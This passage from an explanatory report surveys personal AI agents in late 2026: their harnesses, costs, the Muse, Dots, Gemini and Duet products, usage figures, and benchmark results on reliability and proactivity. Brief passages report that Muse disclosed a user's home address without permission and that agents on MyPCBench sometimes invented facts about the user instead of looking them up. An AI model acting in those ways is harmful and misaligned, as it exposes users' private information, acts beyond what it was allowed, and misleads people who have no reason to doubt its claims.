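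To handle this, the harness that Jang and colleagues used gives the model only the 20 most recent screenshots and replaces each older one with a line of text. The model still receives the full written list of its actions. By turn 60, it can't see any screenshot from before turn 41. If a price appeared at turn 30, the model still has it only if it wrote the price down.

Context windows have become large, and models use them better than before. OpenAI tested whether its models could pick out the right one of eight similar passages in texts of roughly 512,000 to a million tokens. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 73.8%. But an agent that serves one person every day will eventually fill any window. When that happens, the model usually summarises the work so far and continues from the summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can leave out details, such as why an earlier attempt failed.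 In Codex, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes that carry over between windows, and can search earlier windows for anything the notes omit. This feature was still experimental when OpenAI released the model.

An agent can also pass part of a job to a helper agent, a separate run of a model with its own context window. The helper receives a short assignment and returns a short result, so the main agent doesn't have to read the steps in between. Voorhees divides work similarly by hand. When an idea he has discussed with his Dot grows into a full project, he moves it to a separate Codex thread and leaves the Dot to manage it.

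A helper has only the information in its assignment, and Gemini's phone calls depend on the brief in the same way. If Woodward has to be at work by ten but neither his calendar nor the brief mentions it, the caller may accept a 9:30 appointment that a human secretary who had worked for him for a year would have refused.

### What an errand costs

Users rarely see the cost of the computing. Google has made Gemini's task mode free in six countries, and Faisal notes that it has published no per-minute cost for its calls. According to Voorhees, OpenAI did not count Dots' work against a subscriber's usage allowance at launch.

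TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that Dots run on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI charges developers $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for that model. An errand might take 50 turns of computer use, with 10,000 tokens of instructions, 1,500 tokens added each turn, mostly for the screenshot, and 200 tokens written by the model per turn. Because the harness sends the record again every turn, the model would read about 2.4 million tokens, and the errand would cost about $25. Keeping only the last 20 screenshots would reduce that to about $18. OpenAI has separate rates for text it has stored from an earlier call, which should bring the real cost well below either figure.

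The same errand would cost much less with connectors, about 60 cents if it took five turns and each added 500 tokens. An agent company that pays for its users' computing therefore has a strong reason besides speed to prefer connectors.

Waiting can be expensive too. If an agent wakes every hour and reads 20,000 tokens of instructions, notes and new mail, the input would cost about $144 a month at the same prices, even if the agent never found anything to do. A cheaper model could reduce that cost, and an event trigger would avoid most of these checks.

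## Which personal agents can people use at the end of 2026, and what do they do?

At the beginning of 2026, people who wanted an always-on personal agent had to install one themselves. The best known was OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published in November 2025 as Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot in January, after Anthropic complained that the original name was too close to Claude, and OpenClaw a few days later. It ran on the user's own computer and took instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram or another messaging app. It also checked at regular intervals whether anything needed doing. The user had to supply the model, usually by paying a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI for access.

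OpenClaw is open source, so anyone can read and change its code. By the end of January, more than 100,000 people had starred it on GitHub, the site where programmers share their work. Stars are bookmarks, so they don't measure daily use. Installing OpenClaw took some technical skill, and a careless setup could expose the user's files and passwords. Some people bought a small Mac just to run it. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February and promised to support OpenClaw as a separate open-source project.

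The products that large companies released later in the year do much the same job. The main difference is that the agent runs in the company's data centre, so users don't have to install anything or leave a computer switched on.

### Muse

Meta launched Muse on 8 September. Users message it in a chat that resembles a text thread, and they can name it, design its avatar and choose how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). They can also message it in WhatsApp. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says it can send e-mail, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate, for example to get a better price for a used car or to lower a bill.

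Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and it makes suggestions without being asked. It might turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, or propose a menu for a dinner party and recall the guests' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. These examples are close to what Jeeves does for Wooster, but they come from an advertisement. Meta gives no figure for how often people find such suggestions useful.

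By default, Muse asks before it sends an e-mail or buys anything. The user decides what Muse may do in each connected app, such as reading mail but not sending it. Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, which creates a single-use card number. Link also covers lost or damaged goods and offers free returns on eligible purchases. These protections partly make up for Muse's shopping mistakes, because a user who can return the wrong shoes for free loses only some time, but they don't help when Muse sends an e-mail to the wrong person.

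Most uses of Muse are free, and people who want more can subscribe. Meta says Muse has no advertising (The Next Web, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). Instead, Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Zuckerberg said Meta already earns several hundred dollars a year from each American who uses its apps, and he expects Muse to bring in more than that. If the fee were 5%, a user would have to buy $6,000 of goods through Muse each year for Meta to earn $300.

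Such a fee works much like a commission, so Meta has a financial interest in which shop Muse chooses. Osmonbekov points out that Meta would also gain influence over which sellers people discover.

### Dots

OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September, three weeks after Muse. *Introducing dots* describes them as agents "built to handle everything". At first, consumers needed a Pro subscription, which costs $100, $200 or $500 a month depending on usage, according to ClawBeat's *Full Guide to OpenAI dots* (2026). Schock's *OpenAI Dots* (2026) reports that Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area had to wait.

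On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and opened them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Users must be 18 or older. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Plus costs $20 a month and that neither Muse nor Anthropic's equivalent had yet reached European consumers. At OpenAI's developer prices, a single errand that a Dot does by clicking could cost about as much as a month of Plus, so OpenAI may be relying on connectors and light use by subscribers to limit its costs.

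OpenAI describes several everyday jobs for a Dot. It might notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, watch several websites for an apartment that fits the user's budget, or rearrange shifts at a volunteer event after finding a conflict. In another example, a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. The Dot checks whether the shop matches lower prices and starts a refund request once the user approves.

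A Dot's unsolicited research uses read-only tools, TechSpot reports, so it cannot send messages, change anything in a connected app or control a browser. In the television example, it can find the lower price by itself, but applying for the refund requires a separate check. Users must approve all purchases and change passwords themselves. They can also write rules that allow an action, block it or require approval each time, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI's new AI agent has a 'slow morning'* (2026).

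People can reach the same Dot through ChatGPT, Slack, Microsoft Teams or a voice call. Schock notes that only users in the United States can still pay through OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet. Someone in Germany can therefore have Dot look for a better internet deal but can't use the wallet to pay for it.

### Google, Anthropic and the older assistants

Google launched its agent in May as Spark and now calls it Tasks in Gemini. It cost $19.99 a month until 17 November, when Google made it free in six countries. Google also announced closer integration with Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, Calendar and Docs. Gemini differs most clearly from the other agents in making phone calls to businesses.

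Anthropic announced Claude Duet on 21 October as a research preview, an early version for a limited group. US subscribers to the Pro and Max plans can join a waiting list. *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) describes it as aimed at professionals and small-business owners, who have invoices, payroll and customers to deal with. Anthropic hasn't said what it will cost after the preview.

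Anthropic's product page, *Claude Duet*, shows a scripted demonstration in which Duet works for the owner of a chain of cafés. The tasks are closer to a chief of staff's work than to errands. Duet's morning brief reports that all three finalists for a job have interviews that day, that a customer wants changes to a $410,000 renewal and that a new café needs a health permit. Duet has already filled in the county's permit form, and the owner only has to approve the $640 fee in Link. It has also updated a presentation for investors with the latest quarter's figures. When the owner complains that one slide is too busy, Duet splits it in two. It then drafts the e-mail to the investors and asks before sending it.

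Duet checks the connected accounts every few hours. That is often enough for a message from a garage moving the next day's appointment, but not for one from a friend asking whether you are free for dinner in an hour. The checks count against the subscriber's usage limit even when the subscriber sends no messages, and Shao reports that continual checking would reach the limit much faster.

| Agent | Price and countries | What it can reach | What it does unasked | Phone and payment | What it hands back |
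|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Free for most uses; US and Canada | Its own browser and the apps the user connects | Makes suggestions and continues tasks with the app closed | Pays through Link; Meta withdrew an internal trial of calls by human contractors | E-mails and purchases, for approval |
| Dots | Included in ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month and in higher plans; worldwide, in supported regions | More than 4,000 apps, its own browser and one connected Mac | Researches with read-only tools and proposes next steps | Takes voice calls from its user; ChatGPT Wallet works only in the US | Purchases, for approval; password changes |
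| Gemini Tasks | Free in six countries | More than 60 apps, Google's own services and websites | Runs on a schedule or in the background | Phones US businesses; pays bills and orders groceries | Details of a call, before dialling; questions its instructions don't cover |
| Claude Duet | Included in Claude Pro and Max during the preview; US waiting list | More than 6,000 connectors and plugins | Sends a morning brief and checks accounts every few hours | Pays through Link | Payments and decisions, for approval |

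These descriptions come mostly from the agents' makers. All four agents check with the user before spending money or taking other sensitive steps, so someone who delegates twenty errands a week may still have a fair number of messages to answer.

Grok Bots, built on Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, let one person run several agents. The approach is popular enough that OpenAI plans to offer multiple Dots too, according to Voorhees.

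Alexa and Siri, the best-known assistants of the 2010s, are also changing. Amazon rebuilt Alexa around language models as Alexa+ and opened it to everyone in the United States in February 2026, free for Prime members. It can book a table or a ride through partner companies, much as Alexa's old skills did, but it can handle looser requests. Apple postponed its more personal Siri in 2025. In January 2026, Apple and Google, which makes one of Siri's main rivals, announced that Apple's next generation of models, including those behind Siri's new features, would be based on Gemini.

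### What reviewers found

OpenAI's favourite example of what Dots can do comes from an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication for some work. His Dot identified the unbilled work, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. TechSpot and The American Bazaar both repeat the story, but they got it from OpenAI, which could choose the best result from all its early testers.

Shipper (2026), an independent reviewer, describes a similar experience in *Vibe Check* after testing a Dot for several days before the launch. While he was rescheduling a flight, it warned him that the new time would clash with a meeting someone had proposed in a Slack message he hadn't read. It also sorted his incoming e-mail and Slack requests so he could deal with them without opening his inbox. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* likewise reports that a Dot spotted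 something its reviewer had completely missed, and calls unprompted help the best thing about the product.

These accounts make it plausible that a Dot can connect facts from different apps before its user does. They can't show how often it fails to, because reviewers can't notice a warning that it should have given but didn't. To measure that, someone would have to go back through the user's messages and list everything a good assistant would have raised.

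Shipper nevertheless found the Dot too buggy to recommend. It dropped messages, and it often had problems with permissions or couldn't connect to the browser inside ChatGPT. Both he and the Dot got confused about whether it should work on its own computer, in that browser or in a separate conversation it had started. He still turned to it more often than he started a new coding session, and he expected OpenAI to fix many of the faults within a week or two. His verdict is therefore good evidence about the launch version but weaker evidence about the version that reached Plus subscribers in December.

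At the launch, Holly Li of OpenAI's product team asked a Dot called Dottie on stage for an update on the previous night's user testing. Dottie acknowledged the request, then went silent for about ten seconds. When Li asked again, it said it was still checking. Such a delay hardly matters when an agent is working overnight, but on a phone call the other person might well have hung up.

Two of the limits Voorhees describes come from the design, so bug fixes alone won't remove them. Each user can have only one Dot, and all their conversations with it go into one long thread that mixes work and personal matters. Search didn't work in that thread when he tried it, so he had to scroll back to find things the Dot had given him earlier in the day. He suspects OpenAI allows only one Dot because it is worried about running out of computing capacity. Voorhees would like Dots to join a private network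 of the user's devices through Tailscale, as Muse can, to get around the limit of one connected Mac.

TechSpot reports that after employees raised privacy concerns, Meta withdrew an internal experiment in which human contractors handled calls for Muse. One contractor had made a racist remark during a call. Eleven years earlier, Facebook had used contractors to run M. People who confide in a software agent may not expect a stranger to learn what they have told it. The experiment also makes Muse's abilities harder to judge, because a contractor's successful call doesn't show whether the software could have made it.

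Muse also gave out a user's home address without permission, and Amazon has blocked it from shopping on its site. A reviewer might not see either problem in the first week of use.

### Who uses them, and for what

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent by 21 October, about six weeks after the launch. About a quarter of them (roughly 2.5 million) used it on any given day. Zuckerberg gave both figures on Meta's quarterly earnings call. News reports of the 10 million, including the Associated Press's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), repeat the figure from that call without independently confirming it.

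Ten million is about one in forty people in the two countries, a lot for a six-week-old product. But setting up a free agent takes little commitment, and Meta can promote Muse to the large audience of its other apps. Zuckerberg also said that Muse was at more than twice Threads' starting level, but didn't make clear what he was comparing. He can't have meant total accounts, because Threads, Meta's text-based social network, signed up 100 million people in its first five days in 2023. He may have meant the share of users who return each day.

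Shopping is the most common use of Muse, and the average purchase is more than $200, according to Zuckerberg. Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week because people were buying more than either company had expected. This is better evidence of delegation than the number of accounts, since people were trusting the agent with money. Most purchases could still be small, though. If nine people buy $50 of groceries and a tenth buys a $1,600 holiday, the average is $205. Buyers also approve each purchase, so the sales are stronger evidence that people want help with shopping than that they have stopped supervising it.

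Other records suggest a wider range of uses. Jang and colleagues collected 2,749 OpenClaw requests for MyPCBench, their test of personal tasks. The requests show what people wanted from an agent before Meta or OpenAI had suggested what to ask for. But they over-represent people willing to install OpenClaw, who are more likely than most to want help with files, code and servers.

The largest study of what people ask agents to do came from Perplexity, an AI search company, in December 2025. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of millions of interactions with Perplexity's web browser, Comet, and its built-in agent. Personal matters accounted for 55% of requests to the agent, work for 30% and education for 16%. The broad topics of productivity and learning made up 57% of requests. The two largest narrower categories, help with courses and shopping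 for goods, together made up 22%.

Perplexity's study is also a company's analysis of its own product, but it gives its categories and percentages in far more detail than an earnings call does. The users it covered were early adopters, concentrated in richer and better-educated countries and in jobs such as software and finance. That may explain why studying and office work were more common than shopping. Muse, by contrast, came with a wallet already attached, and Meta offered it to anyone with a phone.

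Yang and colleagues also sorted the requests into 90 kinds of task and found that the ten most common made up 55% of the requests. A company could therefore satisfy a large share of requests by making an agent good at a few kinds of task, as Apple and Amazon did with Siri and Alexa. But a user who wants a butler will eventually ask for one of the other 80 kinds, which make up the remaining 45%.

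## How often do agents complete a personal task correctly?

Demonstrations and reviews show that an agent can run an errand, but not how often it fails. Researchers measure this by giving agents many tasks to do on a computer and checking each result against a list of requirements. The strictest measure is the full success rate, the share of tasks in which an agent met every requirement, with no credit for partial work. It suits errands because someone who has to correct the date on every dinner invitation before it goes out is still doing part of the job.

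### One man's records in 17 apps

MyPCBench, which Jang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released in June 2026, is the test closest to a personal agent's job. Its simulated computer belongs to Michael Scott, the manager in the television comedy *The Office*. He is already logged in to 17 web apps that imitate Gmail, WhatsApp, Chase, Uber, DoorDash and other services. The apps hold 2,398 e-mails, 1,812 bank transactions, 679 calendar events and 402 food-delivery orders.

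The records fit together as a real person's would. For example, Michael's trip to Philadelphia appears in a lodging booking, two bank charges, a calendar entry, two boarding passes, three e-mails and some chat messages. Jang and colleagues also planted a few contradictions, so an agent that reads only one source can make mistakes.

The 184 tasks were adapted from requests by OpenClaw users, leaving out any that a simulated computer can't handle, such as "call my mom". About a third are single actions. In one, the agent has to check that Pam is among Michael's contacts, send her $100 and add a memo. In another, it has to determine whether he can afford both the Jamaica and Barbados trips he has booked, given his credit-card balance. Another task is to work out from past orders what he usually tips on food delivery, because no app records the usual amount. Just over two-thirds of the tasks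 involve more than one app.

Each task has 3 to 13 requirements, with an average of 6.5. A small version of Google's Gemini judges them one at a time from the agent's list of actions and its screenshots. Any judging mistakes add up, so if the judge wrongly failed 2% of met requirements, an agent that did everything right would have a full success rate of only about 88%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the six models, completing 55.4% of the tasks in full. With partial credit it scored 81.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 39.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 29.3%.

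Tasks that involved more apps were harder. Opus completed 66% of the tasks that involved one app but 36% (eight of 22) of those that involved seven or more. GPT-5.5 completed one of those 22 (4.5%). The physiotherapy booking that Berners-Lee and his colleagues imagined would be towards the hard end of this range.

Agents don't always find the same tasks hard as people do. Opus completed 9 of the 11 tasks that required it to infer a habit, such as the usual tip, but only 7 of the 13 that required a single fact, such as Michael's status in an airline's loyalty scheme. With so few tasks of each kind, the difference could be luck.

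### What went wrong

When agents missed a requirement, it was usually because they stopped early or never opened a necessary app. On one task, an agent visited nine apps but never opened the one where it was supposed to reserve a table. On another, it searched Michael's chats at length for a list of award categories that was in his Documents folder.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, accounted for 235 of the 354 cases of early stopping, and Opus for 28. More actions would not have helped GPT-5.5 much, since its total of completed tasks had almost stopped growing by the 60th action. Opus's total was still rising near the limit of 100.

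In 31 cases, an agent made up a fact about Michael that it could have looked up. This was the rarest kind of failure, but it may be the worst for users because they have no reason to doubt the invented fact, such as a figure for their usual tip. By contrast, they would discover a missing reservation by the time they reached the restaurant.

### Newer models and shifting scores

All six models are old by the standards of December 2026. Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from 15 July, lists Claude Opus 4.8 first at 62.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 55.4%. The Opus 4.8 figure comes from the developers of a rival agent, Qwen-CUA, who allowed 200 steps instead of 100. We can't infer from either score how well GPT-6 Astra, the later model that runs Dots, would do.

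The leaderboard also gives some of the original models higher scores than the paper does, with no explanation. GPT-5.5 rises from 29.3% to 45.1% and Sonnet 4.6 from 39.1% to 50.5%. Sonnet averages 45.8 actions in both places, so Jang and colleagues may have regraded the same runs differently. If the same model can gain 11 points between the paper and the leaderboard, the seven-point difference between Opus 4.6 in June and Opus 4.8 in July is weak evidence of progress.

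### Why agents do better on an empty desktop

On OSWorld, the best-known test of computer use, about ten models had passed the human baseline of 72.4% by June 2026, according to gentic.news. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which covers a corrected version of the test, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best complete agent system at 90.2% in August.

Several models have scores on both tests. The OSWorld-Verified scores in the table come from R&D World (2026) for GPT-5.5, Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* for Sonnet and Qwen, and *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper that introduced the test's successor, for Opus 4.8.

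| Model | OSWorld-Verified | MyPCBench, June paper | MyPCBench, July leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | Not tested | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 29.3% | 45.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 39.1% | 50.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 41.8% | 2.7% | 6.5% |

Even with the higher July scores, every model scores at least 20 points lower on Michael Scott's computer in MyPCBench than on OSWorld. GPT-5.5 scores higher than Sonnet on OSWorld but lower on MyPCBench, so OSWorld scores don't reliably predict which model would make the better assistant.

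Part of the gap comes from task length. The median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, and few tasks involve more than one or two applications. The data on the computer also matters. In most tests of this kind, the instructions name the application to open, and it contains only the data needed for that task. An agent asked to repeat "the usual" can't pick the wrong order if the delivery app's history holds only one, but Michael's holds 402, and the agent has to find the restaurant he uses every Friday. The scores can't show how much of the gap is due to length and how much to clutter, because the two tests differ in both.

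Another test from 2026, MacAgentBench, has 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications. Yutori's *MacAgentBench Leaderboard* (2026) ranks Opus 4.6 first, at 73.7%, when it runs in the OpenClaw harness. The model averaged 8.6 steps per task, against 46.5 on MyPCBench, so a higher score is to be expected. In a different harness, Agent-S3, the same model scored 66.9%. Users who compare personal agents only by model therefore overlook the harness, which can change the score by about seven points.

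### Longer tasks

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Many are professional, so it resembles tests of paid work more than MyPCBench does, but some are tasks a butler might be given. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim by following a written guide, finding the amounts in receipts and bank records, and recovering the employee's details from an old report. An e-mail that changes the claim can arrive while the agent is working. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent is supposed to ask the user before submitting anything.

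Opus 4.8 did best in the original tests, with a full success rate of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. Success fell as tasks got longer. Among the models that *OSWorld 2.0* compares by task length, none completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. The agents could generally click in the right places and write working code, but they failed because they lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped checks.

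Newer models do better. Steel.dev, which collects published results, lists full success rates of 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 41.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Each company tested its own model, and Anthropic says it modified the tasks and the grading, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others.

OpenAI reports only a partial score for GPT-6 Astra, 72.6% on the tasks that don't need the internet. Two other agents on Steel.dev's list, with partial scores of 68% and 73%, fully completed 31% and 28% of the tasks, respectively. If Astra follows the same pattern, it fully completes about three in ten. Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because it distinguishes between them better, whereas Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts full completion. Epoch's figure is more useful for deciding what to delegate, since the user has to finish whatever the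 agent doesn't.

### The same errand five times

Jang and colleagues ran each task once. But people repeat many errands, and an agent that orders the groceries correctly one week may get the same order wrong the next.

Two agents can have the same 60% success rate but fail in different ways. One might always complete the same six tasks out of ten and always fail the other four, while the other has a 60% chance of completing any task on each attempt. A user can learn which tasks the first agent fails and not delegate them, but has to check every task the second agent does.

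A single average can't distinguish these agents. A measure called pass^k can, and Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench (tau-bench), a test in which agents handle refunds, cancellations and changed bookings for simulated customers. It is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ, then over T tasks:

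pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Tᵏ) ÷ T

Over five attempts, the steady agent scores 60% and the erratic one 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Developers also use a less strict measure, pass@k, which is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. On that measure the steady agent still scores 60%, but the erratic one scores 99%. Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can generate five solutions and keep the one that works, but it doesn't suit travel, where the agent needs to book the right flight the first time.

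*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks included GAIA's 165 general-assistant tasks, which require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The other 26 were airline tasks from τ-bench, left after earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the original 50.

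The Princeton team scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. An agent gets 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Consistency was low for every model. The team had turned off deliberate randomness in the models where that was possible, so much of the variation had other causes, such as tiny rounding differences when a data centre is busy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

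The team's overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much faster. The newest models in the study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the trend may have changed since.

To test robustness, Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random, for example by timing out, and most models handled these failures well. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning hurt performance more, though the size of the effect varied by model. This matters for a butler because people rarely ask for the same thing in the same words.

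It was safe to let Maes and Kozierok's calendar agents act alone because they were predictable, meaning that their confidence showed when they were likely to be wrong. After each task, the Princeton team asked the model how confident it was. In recent models, average confidence matches the success rate fairly well. But an agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence doesn't help its user decide which results to check. On τ-bench, newer models are generally better at reporting higher confidence for successes than for failures, but they haven't improved on GAIA, where some of the latest have become worse.

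### How failures add up

A single bad step can make a long task fail. If every step succeeds independently with the same probability r, a task of n steps succeeds with probability rⁿ. Opus 4.6 completed 55.4% of the MyPCBench tasks in about 46 steps each, so under this simple model r is the 46th root of 0.554, or about 98.7%, which means one fatal mistake every 78 steps or so. To complete 99% of the tasks, Opus would need about 99.98% reliability per step, or one fatal mistake in roughly 4,600 steps.

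Failures compound across errands in the same way. An agent that completes each errand correctly 95% of the time will complete ten different errands without a failure 60% of the time. That figure rises to 90% at 99% per errand, and falls to about 0.3% at Opus's rate of 55.4%.

Jang and colleagues' results show that real failures aren't independent. Opus earned 81.8% of the credit on tasks with an average of 6.5 requirements. If it had met or missed each requirement independently, it would have completed only about 27% of tasks in full, half as many as it did. Misses are concentrated in some tasks, while others have none. An agent that never opens a necessary app, for example, fails every requirement connected with that app. Success across apps isn't independent either. Opus completed 66% of one-app tasks. If it had independently had the same chance with each app, it would have completed about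 5% of seven-app tasks, but it completed 36% of tasks with seven apps or more.

Agents can also notice and correct their mistakes. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 46-step errand. If it never corrects itself, it completes 39% of such errands. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it completes 91%. Better checking can therefore help a user as much as a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes.

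The agents in the original OSWorld 2.0 tests devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from errors and repairing them, with Opus 4.7 at about 5%. This low share is a concern because the agents left most tasks unfinished, though it would be fine for an agent that rarely went wrong.

Some mistakes can't be undone, such as a mistaken e-mail that a client has already read. Commercial agents reduce this risk with approval steps, where they stop and ask for the user's consent. But approval steps can't catch omissions, such as a restaurant reservation that the agent never tries to make, and omissions were the most common failures on MyPCBench.

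## Can agents work out what a user wants without being told?

Every task in MyPCBench begins with a request. A butler also has to handle needs that the user hasn't mentioned, and it can act, ask or do nothing. Researchers call it proactivity when an agent meets such a need or asks about it.

### Act, ask or do nothing

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives a rule for making this choice. The agent estimates the probability that the user wants a particular action, weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and picks the option with the highest expected value.

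Suppose an airline cancels a user's morning flight overnight, and one seat is left on a later plane. Buying it is worth 10 if the user still wants to travel. If the user doesn't, the non-refundable ticket costs 90. Doing nothing is worth 0. The expected value of buying is then:

10p − 90(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above 0.9. An agent that is 85% sure should not buy the seat, even though buying would usually be right.

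The best choice can change if the agent can ask the user first. Suppose a text message causes 1 unit of annoyance whatever the reply, and the user replies in time. Asking is then worth 10p − 1, and it is the best choice when p is between 10% and about 98.9%. An agent that is 95% sure should therefore ask, though it should buy the ticket if it can't ask. If the message would wake the user and cause 8 units of annoyance, asking is best only when p is between 80% and about 91%. At 9 units or more, asking is never the best choice.

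Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, a program that read messages in Microsoft Outlook and offered to schedule the meetings they mentioned. He wanted it to behave like "an intuitive, courteous butler". LookOut estimated p with a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Users could set its thresholds for asking and acting, much as Maes's users did. Horvitz also found that people spent longer on long messages before they wanted help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

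LookOut had to recognise only one kind of request, while a personal agent has to recognise thousands, and nobody has told the agent how good or bad each outcome would be for the user. Companies partly avoid the problem with fixed rules. For example, requiring an agent to always ask before buying amounts to assuming that a wrong purchase is so bad that no level of confidence justifies buying without asking.

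### How an agent remembers its user

To estimate what a particular person wants, an agent needs knowledge of that person, which current agents store mostly as text. After a conversation, an agent may save a note such as "prefers aisle seats". It may also search old conversations, e-mails and files for passages relevant to the current request, a technique called retrieval. Or it may maintain a profile, a summary of the user's job, family and tastes that the harness places before each request. The model receives all of this in its context window, along with the request.

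Saving memories as text leaves the model unchanged, whereas LookOut could retrain its classifier on its user's mail. Text memories let a company serve millions of people with one model, and users can correct or delete a note they can see. But a note has no effect unless the harness gives it to the model at the right time, and a habit that nobody has put into words may never become a note.

Notes also go out of date and contradict other records. Suppose a note from March says the user is vegetarian, but the October delivery history shows a chicken curry every Friday. The user may have started eating meat or be ordering for someone else, so the agent can't simply trust the newest record. An explicit correction is easier to handle. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that memory systems readily incorporate a user's retraction. However, few people tell their software each time they change their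 mind.

### What the request leaves out

*π-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can fill in what a request omits. It has 100 tasks for five users simulated by GPT-5.4: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each user works with the agent for 20 sessions, and some later tasks depend on earlier ones. If the agent neither acts on an unstated want nor asks about it, the user eventually states it.

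In one task, the researcher asks for a week of meals at 20 to 30 yuan each. Earlier sessions have established the researcher's body measurements and preference for tables. The researcher also wants, but doesn't mention, protein, fat and carbohydrate figures for each meal and a fallback if a meal isn't available. Claude Opus 4.6 first replied with a table of meals available on or near campus, but the researcher had to ask for the nutritional figures and the fallbacks.

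The benchmark gives two scores. Proactivity is the share of hidden wants that the agent met unprompted or asked about. Completion is the share of checklist items the agent had satisfied by the end, after the user had revealed everything. The last three columns of the table show how the hidden wants came to light. These columns pool the wants from all tasks, whereas the proactivity score is an average over tasks, so the figures don't match exactly.

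| Model | Proactivity | Completion | Agent met the want unprompted | Agent asked | User had to say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0 | 65.6 | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5 | 67.6 | 61% | 11% | 28% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0 | 64.1 | 63% | 10% | 26% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 58.4 | 52.1 | 50% | 11% | 38% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1 | 61.6 | 44% | 10% | 46% |

Kimi is four points behind GPT-5.4 on completion but 24 behind on proactivity. Someone using Kimi would get nearly as good a result but would have to tell it much more about what they want. The gap between completion and proactivity is widest in legal handovers, where the nine models averaged 84.1% on completion and 38.1% on proactivity. They could draft the document, but they often didn't notice that papers were missing or that someone had to follow up.

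None of the nine models asked questions often, and they uncovered only 8% to 12% of hidden wants by asking. Even after the user had stated every remaining want, the best model missed about a third of the items on the completion checklist.

GPT-5.4 also does the grading and might favour its own work, but human experts disagreed with fewer than 3% of its judgments in a sample. A more serious limitation for judging a butler is that agents lose no proactivity points for unwanted suggestions, so an agent that pestered its user with questions could score well.

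### Asking today for what tomorrow needs

In π-Bench, a question helps with the current task. A good human assistant also asks about things that will matter later, such as whether the user minds crowded events, before an invitation needs an immediate reply. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 simulated users who had 284 standing preferences between them. The agent first worked through about 28 everyday sessions with each user, who revealed a preference only if the agent asked about it. Then the user went offline, and the agent faced one new task for each preference.

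Eight models passed between 15.0% and 23.7% of these later tasks. When the researchers gave them the relevant preference, the models passed between 82.5% and 96.7%. So the agents could usually follow a preference once they had it, but they hadn't asked for it.

Telling the agents that they could ask about lasting preferences helped little, and most still rarely asked. The researchers then told them to ask one such question in every session. Seven of the eight complied, but only 6% to 10% of their questions were about a hidden preference. These agents uncovered 10% to 16% of the preferences, or about two of a typical user's 14. Neither instruction closed more than 15.5% of the gap.

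The test is deliberately hard. Wu and colleagues kept only preferences that a sensible agent wouldn't guess, and nothing in the everyday sessions showed which ones would matter. It isn't clear how many of them a new human assistant would have found. The test is easier than real life in one respect, because the preferences never changed or conflicted.

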